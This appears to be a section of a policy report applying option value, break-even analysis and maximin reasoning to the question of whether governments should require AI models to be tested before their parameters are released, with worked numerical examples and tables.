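The main reason to test a model before release is that the developer may learn something before taking a step it cannot undo. For example, a company that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. The comparison between releasing a model now and releasing it later leaves out this reason to test.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry worked out the value of waiting in such cases. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers the development of natural areas. A government that preserves a forest now can still clear it next year, but clearing it is irreversible. If the government may learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is, preserving it now has an extra advantage, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

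We can apply this to AI with a two-period example. Suppose releasing a model brings benefits of $10 billion in the first year and $20 billion in the second. The model has a small chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes the $14.2 trillion disaster in the second year. A test costs $1 billion, takes the whole first year and always correctly identifies whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the developer never releases it. The table gives the expected value of each choice without discounting.

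| Choice | 0.05% chance of danger | 0.1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $22.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Wait a year without testing, then release | $12.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Test for a year, then decide | $19.0 billion | $19.0 billion |

When the chance of danger is 0.1%, testing is the best choice. An official who overlooked the opportunity to learn would compare the first two rows and conclude that waiting wastes $10 billion. The option value is the amount by which learning improves the value of waiting. Waiting with the test result is worth almost $20 billion before the cost of the test, so the option value is about $14.2 billion. That exceeds the $10 billion of lost benefits plus the $1 billion spent on the test.

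When the chance of danger is 0.05%, the option value is only about $7.1 billion, and the developer should release the model now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value, though never negative in their model, can be smaller than the cost of waiting, so irreversibility alone does not justify delay. They also warn against adding option value as a separate benefit. The third row of the table already includes it, so adding it would count it twice.

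Without discounting, testing becomes the better choice when the chance of danger exceeds 0.078%. This threshold rises to 0.079% at a 2% discount rate and 0.083% at 7%. The quality of the test makes a larger difference. If it detects only 60% of dangerous models, the threshold without discounting rises to 0.13%.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Option value cannot exceed the value of the information that the delay produces. Hanemann (1989) showed this in *Information and the concept of option value* for a choice between full development and none. If a test could not detect the danger, or if the developer would release the model whatever the result, the information would be worthless and the delay would have no option value. A six-month pause in which nobody runs new experiments has no option value either, although it might be useful for other reasons, such as giving companies time to repair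 their software.

Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn how much oil there is. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development now, but how much depends on how quickly the information accumulates. If a few wells reveal almost everything, the company should drill a few and then stop to consider the results.

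Some dangers of AI probably fit this description. Testers may not discover how criminals would misuse a model until many people have tried. In that case, a developer could release the model to a limited group through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, before making the parameters public. But this is a poor way to learn about a danger if a single failure could cause irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann thought that for most environmental decisions, people could learn through research without starting the development. Laboratory tests give AI developers at least some opportunity to do the same.

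Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that occurs while governments wait. Similarly, delaying a testing rule until there is better evidence spares developers compliance costs they could never recover, but someone may release a dangerous model in the meantime. A government can repeal a testing rule more easily than it can retrieve a published model, so option value usually favours testing before release. It gives much less support to a ban that would drive researchers out of the field for good.

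There is little evidence on how large option value is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation. Conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. The same may be true of AI tests, whose option value depends mostly on the probability of danger and the size of the harm.

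### Deciding without an agreed probability

Analysts still have to compare each break-even figure with an estimate of the rule's actual effect. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this uncertainty a "major blind spot" in American appraisals and notes that decision theorists have not agreed on a solution.

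Some people think the problem is not real. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that policymakers cannot avoid using probabilities, because every decision implies one. On this view, a government that rejects the hypothetical $1 billion rule when the disaster would come in year 5 is acting as if the tests would cut the disaster's probability by less than 0.0078 percentage points.

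Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that a probability inferred from someone's behaviour need not be accurate. His two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities about cars and strangers, but that does not show they know the true risks. He asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years.

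Both points seem right, but they matter less for a break-even test than for a full estimate of benefits. To adopt the rule, a government only has to believe that the effect is above 0.0078 points. It does not have to know whether the effect is 0.01 or 1.

Break-even analysis works best when experts can agree on limits. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so regulators should adopt it even if they cannot say which figure is more likely. The method fails when the limits are too wide. If experts agree only that a test would cut the risk of disaster by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points, the break-even figure lies inside that range, and regulators cannot tell whether the test is worth its cost.

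A larger possible disaster does not necessarily make the method easier to apply. If the models might kill all 8 billion people on Earth immediately, and every death counted at the American VSL, the rule would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 114 million. Hardly anyone could say whether a test achieves that. Phillips-Robins worries that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could dominate policy, and wants officials to give the numbers and also explain in words how a rule would prevent the harm. He also argues that a claim to save billions of lives should make officials more suspicious of the calculation behind it.

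An official who cannot choose one probability can show the results for several. The table gives the present value of the rule's benefits at discount rates of 2% and 7%, with a constant VSL.

| Cut in probability (percentage points) | Disaster in year 5 | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $129 million / $101 million | $78 million / $19 million | $20 million / $0.2 million |
| 0.01 | $1.29 billion / $1.01 billion | $784 million / $187 million | $196 million / $1.6 million |
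| 0.1 | $12.9 billion / $10.1 billion | $7.8 billion / $1.9 billion | $2.0 billion / $16 million |

At a cost of $1 billion, the choice of rate changes the result in only one of the nine cases, where the cut is 0.1 points and the disaster would come in year 100. That count depends partly on which probabilities the official includes. If she added a cut of 0.03 points, the rule would pass at 2% and fail at 7% for a disaster in year 30.

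The drawback of scenarios is that readers have to decide how much weight to give each one, and may simply average them. The average of the three cuts is 0.037 points, almost all of it from the highest. Adding a fourth scenario of 0.0001 points would lower the average by a quarter without any new evidence. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to treat all possibilities as equally likely merely because we know too little to rank them. A range is most useful when the official explains what would have to be true for each figure to hold.

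Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, without using probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is clearly more sensible.

Following John Rawls, Gardiner considers maximin reasonable when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about what she might gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Phillips-Robins objects that officials cannot decide which threats are realistic without judging how probable they are.

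In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general. He later defends it only when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the potential gains are not hugely different, and caution does not involve extremely large losses. He rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because it assumes people know the probabilities. If the danger might be catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some later prove unnecessary.

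A two-week test of a model that might be very dangerous seems to meet Sunstein's conditions, since users lose little by waiting. A permanent ban on advanced AI does not, because it could prevent large improvements in health and income. Sunstein therefore warns regulators to consider best cases as well as worst cases.

Applied literally, though, maximin would reject even the two-week test. Tests can miss a danger, so in the worst case with the rule, the disaster still happens and developers have also spent $1 billion. That is slightly worse than the worst case without the rule. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics, where no policy can rule out the worst outcome and maximin therefore gives no guidance. An official could reply that testing makes the disaster less likely, but that reply uses probabilities, however rough.

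Maximin also sets no limit on spending when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 hazards of unknown probability and can eliminate each one at a high cost. At $1 billion each, eliminating all 1,000 would cost $1 trillion. The society might then have nothing left for dangers that are less terrible but have a 90% chance of happening.
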